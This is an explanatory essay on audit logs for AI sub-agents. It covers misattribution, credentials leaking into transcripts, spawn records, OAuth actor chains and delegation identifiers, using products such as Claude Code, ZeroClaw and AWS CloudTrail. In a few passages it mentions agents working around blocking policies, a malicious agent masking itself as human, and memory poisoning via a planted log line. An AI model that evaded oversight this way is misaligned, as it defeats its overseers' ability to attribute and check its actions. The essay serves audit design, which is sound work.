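# Audit logs for AI sub-agents: recording who acted, with what permissions and on whose decision, without storing sensitive content

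## How a sub-agent's action reaches a log, and what gets lost

An audit log records who did what in a computer system so that someone can check it later. A typical entry gives a time, an account and an action. This works well enough when each account belongs to one person, or to one program whose behaviour its programmers fixed in advance. It works less well for AI agents, which choose their own steps, and even less well when an agent delegates work to other agents and they all act through one person's account.

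An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, distinguishes a chatbot, which produces text, from an agent, which acts on decisions that the model makes as it runs. The model inside an agent still produces only text. The *agent runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's prompts, checks permissions and carries out *tool calls*, which are the agent's requests to do something outside the model, such as read a file, run a command or query a service. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) bases a security design on this division, treating the model-driven process as untrusted and having the runtime handle network connections.

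One of the tools can start another agent. The agent that calls this tool is the *parent*, and the agent it starts is a *sub-agent* or *child*. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a child in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text that the model can take into account). When the child finishes, the parent receives a summary, which keeps the child's search results and log files out of the parent's context window. As a result, the parent's conversation may not show a step that the child tried and failed, or a file it read along the way.

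### Ana's payment job

Suppose Ana, a developer, asks a coding agent why a payment job keeps failing. We'll label this run of the agent p-7. Ana is the *principal*, the person the agents act for. Her request gives the agent some authority to act for her. This grant of authority is a *delegation*, which we'll label d-1. The work then goes as follows.

1. Ana pastes a database password into her prompt, so that the agent can look at the payment records.
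2. The agent starts a child to investigate. The child's run is c-12, and the grant from parent to child is delegation d-2. The parent copies the password into the child's prompt.
3. The child reads the payment service's logs. One line contains a customer's email address.
4. The child tries to read the database, and the runtime refuses the call.
5. Later an approval arrives, and the child reads the database.
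6. The child opens a ticket about the fault in the company's issue tracker and returns a summary to the parent.

Pasting in the password is careless but common. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 session logs from an agent framework for security work. It reports that the framework's users, including penetration testers, routinely put live credentials into prompts although they know that the framework logs them. Mayoral-Vilches works for the company behind the framework and uses this habit to argue for privately hosted models, which the dataset would help to train, so the company has some interest in the finding.

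### One tool call, from model to service

The ticket in step 6 takes one tool call. To prepare it, the runtime sends the child's model everything in the child's context: its instructions, the parent's task with the password in it, the list of tools, and the results so far, including the log line with the customer's address. The model's reply contains structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, here the ticket's title and description, but nothing has happened outside the model yet.

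Next the runtime decides whether to go ahead. It may apply a rule from a settings file, run a script that returns an answer, or prompt a person. In Claude Code this step emits a `tool_decision` event, which, according to Anthropic, holds the tool's name, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and a rough source for the decision. If the call is accepted, the runtime attaches a credential and sends the request to the ticket service, often through a connector. The connector is commonly a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking models to tools. The service looks up the credential's account, creates the ticket and writes a line in its own log. The runtime then adds the service's reply to the child's context for the next model call and emits a second event, `tool_result`, with a success flag, a duration and the sizes of the input and output.

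A rejected call never runs, so it leaves no `tool_result`. In Ana's case, the refused database read would appear among the decisions but not the results. A reviewer who pulled only the results would see one successful read.

If the runtime uses Ana's own access token for the ticket, the one call can leave entries in five places:

| Log | What the entry for the ticket holds | Whose name it carries |
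|---|---|---|
| Model provider's request log | The model call, perhaps with its full text | The account or key that paid for the call |
| Session transcript | The full text of the call and its result | A session identifier |
| Runtime telemetry | Tool name, decision, outcome, timing | Ana |
| MCP server's log, if it keeps one | The call, perhaps with its arguments | The owner of the credential |
| Ticket service's log | The creation of the ticket | Ana |

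Different parties hold these logs. The transcript may be on Ana's laptop, the telemetry on her company's servers, and the last entry with whichever firm runs the issue tracker.

### Transcript, telemetry and audit record

A *transcript* is the full text of an agent's session, including prompts, model output and tool results. Claude Code writes it to an unencrypted file on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic, anything that passes through a tool goes into that file, and only the operating system's file permissions protect it. Claude Code deletes the file after 30 days by default.

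*Debugging telemetry* helps engineers find out why a system is slow, broken or expensive. Anthropic lists several signals for Claude Code, including metrics, log events and traces. Metrics are running counts of things such as tokens and cost. Log events are structured entries like the two above. A trace is the tree of operations that one request sets off, and each operation is a span. Telemetry can have gaps without much harm, because an engineer can usually diagnose a slow job from some of its requests. Tracing in Claude Code is off by default.

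An *audit record* is a structured entry kept as evidence of one action, grant or decision. Gaps in these records matter because the missing entry may be the one in dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable when it preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reconstruct what happened, check it against policy and identify who was responsible. The paper distinguishes this from observability, which is roughly what debugging telemetry provides.

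An entry's format does not determine whether it is usage data or an audit record. Anthropic presents the same stream of Claude Code events both as a way to monitor usage and cost and as the source for security audits. Whether an event can support an audit depends on whether it reliably arrives, whether anyone could have altered it, and whether it has the fields needed to answer later questions.

### "Ana created a ticket"

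Suppose that someone at the company later wants to know how the ticket came about. The ticket service's log has this line:

> Ana created a ticket

The line correctly names Ana's account, but she did not open the ticket and may not know it exists. The child had no account of its own, so the runtime used her token. Ganesan describes it as normal for coding agents to take over whatever credentials they find in the developer's environment, which leaves the services they call unable to tell the agent's actions from the human's. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% of which relied on static keys or personal tokens. Such a credential can identify its owner but not the agent using it. South also observes that services "often" log agents' calls as if the user had made them, but gives no figure.

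Telemetry from the runtime may be no better. In a session that a developer starts, Claude Code's events attribute commands, file edits and MCP calls to that developer, because the agent does not act under a separate service account. This is reasonable in part, since Ana started the work and her company will want a person to answer for it. But an entry with only one name cannot record both who answers for an action and who performed it.

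The runtime has information about which sub-agent acted. Anthropic's documentation says that when tracing is on, Claude Code's tool spans carry an identifier for the sub-agent that ran the tool and nest under the parent's call. But the request that reaches Ana's ticket service contains only her token.

A log can also omit who delegated a task. Nian and colleagues describe one that shows agent B's call to an outside service but not that agent A gave B the task. If several agents share one service account, the entry may not name any agent or person.

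So the first failure is misattribution: a log credits the child's action to the parent or to the user. From the line about Ana, an investigator cannot work out

- whether Ana, the parent (p-7) or the child (c-12) opened the ticket;
- which delegation covered it, and whether opening tickets was any part of what Ana had asked for;
- what the child had permission to do at that moment;
- who or what allowed the call: a person at a prompt, a saved rule, a script;
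- that the runtime had earlier refused the child a database read, or who or what approved the read afterwards;
- what the child had read before it wrote the ticket, and whether the password or the customer's address went into the text;
- whether other entries are missing, or someone has changed this one.

More entries in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues show that if a policy check needs a certain field and none of the relevant entries has it, the check can't be decided from the log, however many events the log contains. The missing refusal is a good example. They imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent had a clean run or worked its way around a rule. Ana's database read leaves the same kind of gap.

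An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine puts much the same questions to security teams. It followed a run of incidents that included the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI connected that intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The piece suggests that teams test themselves by picking one consequential action that one agent took last week and answering the questions from existing records alone.

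### The log that keeps everything

Someone reading the transcript of run c-12 could answer many of those questions. It would show the child making the call, the refused read, the second attempt and the text of the ticket. It would also contain the password and the customer's email address. The second failure is that a log that keeps everything also keeps secrets, often with more readers and weaker protection than the database the password was for.

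Ana's password is recorded at least three times: in her prompt in the transcript of p-7, in the arguments of the parent's call that starts the child, and in the child's opening prompt. If the child writes the password into its database commands, the refused attempt and the approved one bring the total to five. Claude Code also has a setting that logs the full text of every request to the model, and each request repeats the whole conversation so far. With that setting on and without truncation, a child that calls its model twenty times adds at least twenty more copies.

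*Content capture* means copying prompts, model output, tool arguments or tool results into telemetry. Claude Code's settings for it are off by default. Anthropic warns that captured tool detail can be as sensitive as the session itself, and advises turning capture on only where the receiving system is approved to hold such material.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched 45 real coding-agent sessions from one developer's workstation and found credential-like strings in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 of the sessions. Only 44 of those records were human prompts. The other 1,282 were agents' messages and tool-call arguments, because the agents had repeated the secrets in conversation and passed them into commands. Five distinct tokens accounted for 208 high-confidence matches, an average of about forty copies each. The rate may not carry over to other teams, because the sessions came from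 one person and a pattern search will have flagged some strings that were not secrets. Other teams' agents probably also copy secrets into many records, since agents work by passing text along.

A secret can also enter a log without anyone pasting it. *SlotGuard* (2026) reports a case from an audit of local session logs in which a debugging command listed the running processes. One process had an Azure OpenAI key on its command line, so the key went into the transcript with the command's output. The key was inside a shell expression that supplies a default value, a form that scanners looking for simple assignments easily miss. The customer's email address in Ana's case also enters the log through a tool result, and a credential scanner isn't designed to flag email addresses.

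Trimming the log also loses evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. They count that action as covered but not recoverable, because an auditor can see that it took place but cannot reconstruct it. They treat privacy as a constraint on how to collect and keep evidence, not as a component of auditability. That constraint is severe for Ana's company because the arguments and results an auditor would want contain her password and the customer's address.

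## Telling the child from the parent

A log can show who acted by recording an identifier such as c-12, without storing anything the agent read or wrote, such as passwords or customer addresses. The hard parts are attaching the identifier to every entry and knowing how far to trust it.

In product documentation, "agent ID" can identify either an agent's definition (its instructions, tools and model), which stays the same across many runs, or a single run. Ana's company might define an agent named log-investigator and run it hundreds of times, and c-12 is one of those runs. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026) uses the term in the first sense. Each agent app has a stable `agent_id`, and customers should group their figures by it because display names can change. In Claude Code, `agent_id` identifies a single running sub-agent. An audit record should include both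 the definition and the run, so that a reviewer can see what kind of agent c-12 was and distinguish it from other children that ran at the same time.

### Four ways to mark a child

A runtime has roughly four ways to mark a child as a separate actor, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Marker | Written at spawn | Written on each call | Written at completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session or run number | The number c-12 | c-12 | Often nothing: c-12 just stops appearing |
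| Span nested under the parent's | A span for the parent's call that starts the child | A span inside that one | End time and status of each span |
| Agent identifier plus parent identifier | A record linking c-12 to p-7 | c-12, with p-7 as its parent | A record that c-12 finished |
| Credential of the child's own | The issuer's record that it gave c-12 a credential | c-12, in the log of the service that checked the credential | Expiry or revocation of the credential |

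A run number separates the child's entries from the parent's but doesn't connect them. An investigator who finds child run c-12 has to infer from the timing that parent run p-7 started it. If p-7 started three children in the same second, the investigator can't tell from the timing which child had which task.

Nested spans link a child agent to its parent because each span contains the identifier of the span above it. If a span in the middle is missing, the spans below it are cut off from those above. Nesting is also ambiguous, because it shows that one operation took place inside another but not whether another agent performed the inner one. For example, when tracing is on, Claude Code passes its trace context to the shell commands it runs, so an ordinary script can also add spans beneath a tool call.

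If every entry has both an agent identifier and a parent identifier, a reviewer can read each entry without the others, and losing a span loses only that span's record. But the runtime writes both values, so the reviewer has to trust it. The identifiers also don't reach the ticket service unless something passes them along.

If the child has its own credential, the service can authenticate it as c-12 and write its own log entry, which Ana's runtime can't alter. This protection fails if the child uses another agent's credential. It is also weak when parent and child run in the same process, since code that controls the process can probably use either credential.

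### The spawn record

With any of these markers, the most useful single entry is the one written when the child starts. For Ana's job it might look like this:

```
event:       agent_started
run:         c-12
parent_run:  p-7
spawn_call:  call-31
definition:  log-investigator, version 4
principal:   ana
delegation:  d-2
```

`spawn_call` identifies the exact tool call with which p-7 started the child, so three children started at once can be distinguished. The version number matters because someone may later edit the agent's definition. Anthropic's interface for hosted agents handles this by copying the definition. According to Anthropic, each thread keeps a snapshot of its agent from when the thread began, including its model and the MCP servers it could use. A later entry in the chain of evidence covers the delegation identifier, and this record only needs a field for it.

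Claude Code writes something close to a spawn record on the developer's disk. *Inside the subagent trace file* describes a small manifest beside each sub-agent's transcript, containing the agent's type, the parent's description of the task and the identifier of the parent's tool call. Without that identifier, the post notes, the file's location would not show which call started the child. *Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* found that all 70 sub-agents in three sessions on one machine had an explicit link to a parent. An earlier count gave 140 because it counted files, and each sub-agent leaves two. The link seems reliable on that machine, but it is stored in a local file, and the parent can write anything in the task description.

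In the same study, it was harder to tell whether a sub-agent was still running. One live sub-agent wrote nothing for 601 seconds, so silence is a poor sign that a child has finished, and a log needs a completion record. That record should give c-12's outcome and how many tool calls it attempted, so that a reviewer can compare the total with the entries that arrived. If a spawn record has no completion record, either the run ended abnormally or an entry is missing.

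### ZeroClaw: one identity for parent and child

ZeroClaw is an agent runtime whose documentation openly states what its logs can't show. As of June 2026, its *Delegation & SubAgents* documentation says an agent can hand off work with `spawn_subagent`, which runs the same agent again for a smaller task, or `delegate`, which passes the task to a different configured agent.

In ZeroClaw, a spawned child has the same identifier in the agents table as its parent, the same workspace and the same store of secrets. When the child saves something to memory, ZeroClaw saves it as the parent's. According to the documentation, the two differ only in observability, with the child having its own tracing span and its own key for the conversation history.

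Suppose Ana's agents ran on ZeroClaw. When a parent spawned a child, the runtime would open a logging scope that added the parent's name and a new session key to every log line from the child's run. When the child finished, its final message would go back to the parent as a string with no fixed prefix to search for. To find out whether a child ran at all, an operator would have to look for a new session key that appears mid-turn under the same agent name, which ZeroClaw calls "a thin signal".

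The log lines are less informative when the parent starts several children at once. ZeroClaw permits this even with identical prompts, since running the same task several times can be deliberate. The parent receives each result matched to its own call, but the two fields on the log lines don't identify the call. Three new keys would show that three children ran, but an investigator might have to work out from the content which child belonged to which call.

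The span names can also mislead. ZeroClaw treats scheduled jobs as top-level runs, but their spans are named `subagent`, with a job number and a run number. The children that agents start get spans with a generic name, so a search for `subagent` spans would return the scheduled jobs and miss the actual children. The page's opening paragraph gives a third form of name, built from the agent's alias and a run number.

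In June 2026, ZeroClaw listed a dedicated "subagent started / completed" record as future work, and its `delegate` tool had no dedicated span. A delegated agent has its own identity, which makes its entries easier to recognise, but the handover is less well recorded. The exception is a task delegated in the background, which produces a result file with a task number and a status.

I think the memory problem is the most serious of these because memory persists after the run ends. If a malicious line in the payment logs led the child to save a false "fact", the memory store would show the parent as the author, and the parent would read the entry next month as its own. To find the real source, an investigator would have to match the time of the write against log lines with the child's session key, if those lines still existed.

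### Claude Code: identifiers on spans, not on events

Claude Code has better identifiers in its trace spans. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a sub-agent's spans include its own identifier, `agent_id`, and a `parent_agent_id` for the agent that started it. The log events for tool calls, which are in the stream that most security teams collect, have neither.

| Entry | Which sub-agent run? | Which parent? |
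|---|---|---|
| Model-request span | `agent_id` | `parent_agent_id` |
| Tool span | `agent_id` | `parent_agent_id` |
| `tool_decision` event | No | No |
| `tool_result` event | No | No |
| `subagent_completed` event | No, only the type of agent | No |

The main session has no `agent_id`, and a child it started has no `parent_agent_id`, so a missing value helps tell them apart. In Ana's case, p-7 is the main session, so the child's spans would have c-12 as the `agent_id` and no `parent_agent_id`. If c-12 had started its own child, that child's spans would have c-12 as the `parent_agent_id`.

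To attribute the refused database read, a reviewer would start with the `tool_decision` event, which records Ana's identity, the session, the prompt that started the work and a `tool_use_id` for the call. The tool span has the same `tool_use_id`, so the reviewer can join the two and find c-12. This works only if tracing, which is still in beta, was already on when the call was made.

Without traces, the reviewer can search the transcripts for the `tool_use_id` to see which agent made the call, since each sub-agent has its own file. Anthropic warns that the transcript format is internal and that any release can break this kind of lookup. This method also requires access to the transcripts, which are full of the content the audit log was meant to leave out.

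Events do mark one group of child agents, those in a Claude Code workflow (a script that starts agents). Every event from these agents, or from agents they start, has a workflow run number. The number identifies the group but not the individual agent.

Several other fields distinguish children from the main conversation without identifying individual children. The cost and token counters sort requests into "main", "subagent" and "auxiliary". That is enough to work out what sub-agents cost, but "subagent" also includes requests from hooks that use an agent. A hook is a script or check that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as before a tool call. Hooks that use an agent produce no completion event, so the category covers more than delegated work.

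The `subagent_completed` event records the agent's type, running time, model and number of tool calls, but has no field identifying the run. If p-7 had started two log-investigators, Ana's company would receive two completion events and could not tell from the events alone which belonged to c-12. The agent type may not help either, because Claude Code replaces the names of most user-defined agents with "custom" unless an administrator turns on detailed logging. A reviewer with traces can still compare the event's tool-call count with the number of tool spans for c-12, though it is unclear from the field's definition whether the count includes refused calls.

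A child's spans have not always been nested under the parent's call. Last9's *Claude Code*, a setup guide from a monitoring company, reports that in version 2.1.142 the sub-agents' model requests were in a separate trace with their own session identifier. Anthropic's pages cover releases more than a hundred versions later, so a change between versions could explain the difference. In Last9's account the spans still had their `agent_id`, so a reviewer could have found the child by its identifier but not by nesting.

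### Whose name is on the entry

These fields tell a child from its parent. The user identity on Claude Code's events is a separate matter. In Ana's session it is hers for every agent, but elsewhere the same attribute can mean other things:

- With a direct API key, or through another company's cloud, events have only an installation identifier and a session identifier. Last9 suggests filling the gap with the email address from the developer's Git settings, which any developer can change.
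- In an application built on the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on Claude Code, the identity is that of the application's own credential. Anthropic tells developers to add the end user's identity to each request themselves.
- In Claude Tag, where people call on Claude in a Slack channel, Claude works under an identity that the whole organisation shares. Anthropic advises against using the user fields to work out who made the request.

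A reviewer might take "user" to mean the human who asked, which is true for Ana but not for the Slack channel. Recording how the runtime got the name, along with the name itself, would help. Claude Code does this in one setting. When a developer signs in through a company gateway, the events include a field for the source of the identity, and developers can't override that field.

### OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor

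OpenAI's hosted agents separate child from parent most clearly of the products compared here. In OpenAI's *Tracing*, each agent has its own span with an identifier and a type, either "root" or "subagent". Model responses and tool calls appear under the agent that made them, so a reviewer can attribute each one directly from the trace. One recorded example shows ten tool calls. The root agent made six (two to start sub-agents, three to wait for them and one for its own work), the first sub-agent made one and the second made three.

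However, the spans also hold tool arguments and results, and tracing is on by default. OpenAI builds the trace after the turn ends, so a responder would have to rely on the live session events during an incident.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead identifies the child when it asks for approval. OpenAI says an approval request shows the label of the thread it came from, and the person can open that thread before answering. Ana would at least know that a child was asking to read the database.

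Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub reports activity by agent app in daily and 28-day summaries. These can show that a company's developers used a particular partner's agent, and how often, but not which run took a given action. Cursor, another coding tool, records a sub-agent's requests under the parent's conversation identifier in its billing data, according to a reply in the forum thread *In SDK, sub agent token calculation*. The reply describes this as convenient because one filter returns the whole cost. In an audit, however, it would attribute the sub-agent's requests to the parent, the same error as in Ana's ticket.

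### Carrying the child's identity to another service

Everything described so far stays with the runtime or its vendor. Claude Code can also send its trace context to MCP servers in a header on HTTP requests. A server could log the number in that header, and someone could later match it to c-12's span. But any client can put any number there, so it helps correlate logs but doesn't prove who sent the request.

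The credential is a better place to record the agent's identity. Many services accept access tokens issued under OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extends the standard to define how a client trades one token for another. It separates impersonation, where the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from Ana, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her.

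The delegation case uses a field named `act`, for "actor". For Ana's ticket, the exchange could go like this:

1. The authorization server, which issues tokens, gives p-7 a token with Ana as the subject and p-7 as the actor.
2. The runtime starts c-12 and obtains a credential for it.
3. The runtime sends both to the authorization server: p-7's token as the "subject token", and c-12's credential as the "actor token".
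4. The server issues a new token, signs it, and the child presents it to the ticket service.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "tickets:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "c-12",
    "act": {
      "sub": "p-7"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, c-12, and the inner `act` identifies the previous one, p-7. The oldest actor sits deepest, which can confuse people who expect the parent on the outside. The ticket service can now write "c-12, acting for Ana, after p-7" instead of "Ana".

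RFC 8693 requires the service to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the request. The inner actors in the chain are for information only. So the service may refuse c-12, but it may not use its trust in p-7 as a reason to let c-12 in.

The service should be just as careful in what it infers. The token shows that the authorization server recorded p-7 as an earlier actor, but not that p-7 asked for this ticket, knew about it or even started c-12. If another agent had stolen p-7's token and the server had accepted it in an exchange, the new token would have the same structure, with the thief as the current actor and p-7 nested inside. The standard's optional `may_act` field states who is allowed to become a token's actor. A company that wants to treat the chain as evidence should use this field and keep its own spawn records to compare with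 the token.

The `act` field is optional, so an authorization server can issue an impersonation token that leaves the agents out. Even a service that receives the full chain may log only `sub`, and its log entry would then still read "Ana created a ticket".

### Agent identity in AWS's audit log

In step 2 above, c-12 could obtain its credential through *workload identity*, in which the platform that runs a piece of software confirms its identity, so the software needs no stored password. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview of this from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS assigns the workload an identity based on information from the service that runs it. Customers can then tell apart agents that share one role (a set of permissions that software takes on temporarily) and attribute actions to each agent in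 CloudTrail, AWS's audit log.

The preview covers only two AWS services for running software, so it doesn't cover an agent on Ana's laptop. The platform also verifies only what it can detect, such as a container. If sub-agent c-12 is a second conversation inside p-7's process, the platform probably treats both as one workload.

For laptops, AWS has another mechanism, trusted identity propagation, which sends information about the requester with a request. It was first used to identify people. AWS (2024) announced that services would write the user's identifier into an `OnBehalfOf` element in CloudTrail, so that an entry made under a shared role would still identify the employee. In late 2026 AWS extended the mechanism to carry more context from a company's own identity provider, the system that signs its employees in.

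*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates how to use the extension to separate an engineer's actions from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop.

1. A command-line tool asks a helper program for AWS credentials.
2. The helper checks its environment variables. Coding agents leave identifiers there when they start a program: Claude Code sets a session identifier, and Codex and Amp set thread identifiers.
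3. The helper proves to the identity provider that it is the genuine, unmodified program. This uses App Attest, an Apple feature that arrived on the Mac with macOS 27.
4. The identity provider issues a signed token containing the user, the agent, the agent's session and the laptop's serial number.
5. AWS accepts the token and copies these details into CloudTrail.

If c-12 fetched the payment logs from AWS in this way, part of the entry, simplified, might be:

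```json
"onBehalfOf": { "subject": "ana" },
"transactionContext": {
  "agent": "claude-code",
  "agent_session": "p-7",
  "device_serial": "EXAMPLE123",
  "agent_evidence": "env"
}
```

This is much better than "Ana". The entry is in AWS's log, which Ana's runtime can't reach, and it identifies both the person and the agent session. But it doesn't include c-12, because the helper can read only what the agent product puts in the environment, and Steele's example has no field for a sub-agent. A company could add one if the product put the child's identifier in the environment.

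The evidence for "agent" is also weaker than the evidence for "Ana". App Attest shows that the helper is genuine, but not that its surroundings can be trusted. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start the tool with a clean environment and pass as a human. Recording `agent_evidence: env` is good practice because it shows how the helper reached its conclusion. Steele also suggests access rules that would allow a request from a person and deny the same request from an agent. I would be wary of relying on such a rule for anything important while detection works this way. Detection does seem good enough for finding out which agent session deleted a storage bucket, which is closer to his purpose.

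### Does a short-lived child need its own identity?

Vendors differ on whether a sub-agent gets its own identity. AWS presented IAM for Agents at its December 2026 conference. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, it will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and matching credentials. ZeroClaw lists a separate identity for a spawned child as unsupported, and directs anyone who wants one to `delegate`.

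Separate identities matter mostly outside the runtime. While c-12 uses Ana's token, tickets are misattributed, and nobody can revoke the child's access without also cutting off the parent and perhaps Ana. The service also can't enforce narrower permissions for the child unless it can distinguish the child's calls from the parent's.

One argument for ZeroClaw's design is that parent and child share a single allowance of actions per hour and cost per day, so an agent can't escape its limits by starting children. A system with separate identities would need to combine the children's usage with the parent's, or an agent could get a fresh allowance by starting a child. ZeroClaw's children also run inside the parent's process and can't start children of their own. A separate credential for the child would add little protection there, because anyone who took over the process would have both credentials.

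Sub-agents could also make identities harder to manage. ITPro cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to software rather than people. According to the survey, this growth was creating blind spots. Sub-agents could add to it quickly. The 70 found on one machine came from just three sessions, so a hundred developers with similar habits would create 7,000 in three sessions each. In OpenAI's recorded example, the two sub-agents lasted 24 and 21 seconds, which is too short for anyone to assign each one an owner and schedule an access review.

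I think much of the disagreement comes from using "identity" both for an account in a company directory and for a name in a token. An account needs an owner, periodic review and eventual removal. That makes sense for the agent definition, log-investigator, which may be in use for years. Each run, such as c-12, needs a unique number that appears in all its records. If the run calls outside services or has narrower permissions than its parent, it should also have a short-lived token that contains the number and expires on its own. For a child that runs inside the parent's process and only reads files, the number and a spawn record are probably enough.

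Every field that makes an agent easier to identify also adds detail about the person it works for, so an employer could easily use a log meant to hold agents to account to monitor staff. The CloudTrail entry in Steele's demonstration contains a user name, a laptop's serial number, an internet address, an agent session and a time to the second. Thousands of these entries would show when Ana works, from where, and how much she hands to agents. Claude Code's events include her email address whenever it is available, and sessions that go through a company gateway add the groups she belongs to.

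If the ticket service belongs to another firm, a nested token's `act` chain lets that firm see that Ana uses agents and how they divide the work. RFC 8693 recommends including only necessary information in a token, and the service can't use the inner actors in its access decision. Ana's company could instead send a random run number for c-12 as the only actor and keep the link to p-7 in its own spawn record. The ticket service's log would still distinguish the child from Ana, and an investigator with access to both the log and the spawn record could identify the child and its parent.

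## Tying each action to the delegation that allowed it

A run number shows which agent acted, but one run can act under more than one delegation. Suppose that while c-12 is searching the payment logs, Ana gives its parent, p-7, a second task: closing stale tickets in the issue tracker. Over the next few minutes, p-7 reads a settings file, reads some tickets and closes two of them. The log entries for these actions all name Ana and p-7. If one of the closed tickets was about the payment fault, Ana's company will want to know which of her two requests covered closing it, but it can't tell from those names.

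Traces help less than one might expect. A trace groups operations because one set off another, while a delegation groups them because the same grant of authority covers them. The two groupings often match, but they needn't. Take Ana's original job, and assume that the approval for the database read arrives an hour later and that the runtime opens a new trace when the child resumes:

| Action | Run | Trace | Delegation |
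|---|---|---|---|
| Start the child | p-7 | T1 | d-1 |
| Read the payment logs | c-12 | T1 | d-2 |
| Read the database (refused) | c-12 | T1 | d-2 |
| Read the database (approved) | c-12 | T2 | d-2 |
| Open the ticket | c-12 | T2 | d-2 |

Trace T1 contains actions under both delegations, and delegation d-2 covers actions in both traces. A reviewer who retrieved T2 to investigate the ticket would see a successful database read but not the earlier refusal.

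### Two graphs over the same events

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, turn this difference into a formal model. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs. They define a delegation as a lasting authorization that a person or service issues to an agent, with a scope that doesn't depend on any one trace. The model has these parts:

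- **E** is the set of recorded events. With the causal links between them, they form the *execution graph*, which tracing captures.
- **D** is the set of delegations. With a link from each delegation to any that an agent created under it, they form the *authority graph*.
- **R_auth** is a set of pairs (d, e), each meaning that event e ran under delegation d. These pairs connect the two graphs.

The authority graph for Ana's original job has one link, from d-1 to d-2, and the last column of the table above gives R_auth.

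Mishra and Sharad also use the model to measure the mismatch, by counting the causally separate groups of events that each delegation spans. The count for d-2 is two. If the count is above one, a search by trace returns only part of what happened under the delegation. The opposite mismatch occurs when a trace contains more than one delegation, as T1 does.

### What a log without the field can't settle

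Ordinary telemetry captures at least part of the execution graph. If it has no record of R_auth, Mishra and Sharad prove, nobody can work out R_auth from the telemetry alone. Their illustration is a stream of six events from one agent that holds two overlapping delegations, here called X and Y to keep them apart from Ana's:

```
e1   Drive        read    trace A
e2   Slack        read    trace B
e3   Drive        read    trace A
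e4   Confluence   read    trace B
e5   Slack        post    trace B
e6   Drive        write   trace A
```

The paper assigns these events to X and Y in two ways, once by trace (X covers everything in trace A) and once by tool (X covers everything in Drive). As printed, the two assignments are the same, because the Drive events are exactly the events in trace A. The example would work if one of the assignments instead gave X the four reads and Y the post and the write, which would leave the log unchanged. A later example works as printed. It has five events across two tools, with each event in its own trace, and an analyst could group them into one task by time, two by tool or five by trace.

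The proof doesn't depend on either example:

1. Take any log with at least two events, whose fields don't reflect delegation.
2. Pick some of the events, but not all of them. Assign those to X and the rest to Y.
3. Pick a different selection and assign the events again in the same way.
4. The log is identical in both cases, because nothing in it depends on the assignment.
5. So no method that uses only the log can tell which assignment is true.

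With six events, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 assignments that give each delegation at least one event.

The proof relies almost entirely on step 1, because an investigator can't recover a fact from a log if that fact has no effect on the log. The result therefore depends on the premise that standard telemetry lacks the field. When that premise fails, the investigator can sometimes rule out assignments. For example, if there is a record of what each delegation permitted, and X permitted only reading, then the post and the write must belong to Y, which leaves 15 of the 62 assignments possible.

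If a run has only one delegation, all its entries fall under that delegation. For example, c-12's spawn record lists d-2, so every entry marked c-12 falls under d-2. Run p-7 is harder because it took two requests from Ana. Starting a new run for every grant would avoid much of this problem in the runtime's own logs, but the ticket service's log would still have to include the run number.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) independently reach a similar view on whether real telemetry lacks the field. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, observes that existing audit mechanisms don't consistently represent delegation.

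### Issuing the identifier at a gateway

Since nobody can reliably work out the delegation afterwards, something has to record it when the agent acts. Mishra and Sharad give this job to a *gateway*, a component between the agents and their tools that tool calls pass through. For Ana's job it would work like this:

1. Ana starts the task. The gateway authenticates her, issues the identifier d-1 and records the time.
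2. The parent starts the child. The gateway issues d-2 and records d-1 as its parent.
3. The child makes a tool call. The gateway attaches d-2, translates the tool's own operation name into a common verb such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke", and writes an entry.
4. If a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway still writes an entry and marks the delegation as unknown.

With the paper's field names, the entry for the ticket might be:

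```
time:                  2026-12-03T15:42:10Z
event_id:              e-5
delegation_id:         d-2
delegation_parent_id:  d-1
principal.user_id:     ana
agent.agent_id:        log-investigator
agent.instance_id:     c-12
tool.name:             tickets
tool.operation:        tickets.create
action.semantic:       write
action.outcome:        success
```

The entry contains no prompt and none of the ticket's text. The gateway chooses the verb based on the operation's name and the type of resource, so it doesn't need to inspect what the child wrote. Without shared verbs, an investigator looking for every write under d-2 would have to know each tool's name for a write.

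To find everything that followed from Ana's first request, a query starts with d-1, adds every delegation whose parent is d-1, then adds their children, and so on until none are left. It then returns every event under those delegations. For Ana's job, this returns all five actions, while a query for d-1 alone returns only the call that started the child. Neither query depends on the traces, so the hour's wait for approval doesn't affect the results.

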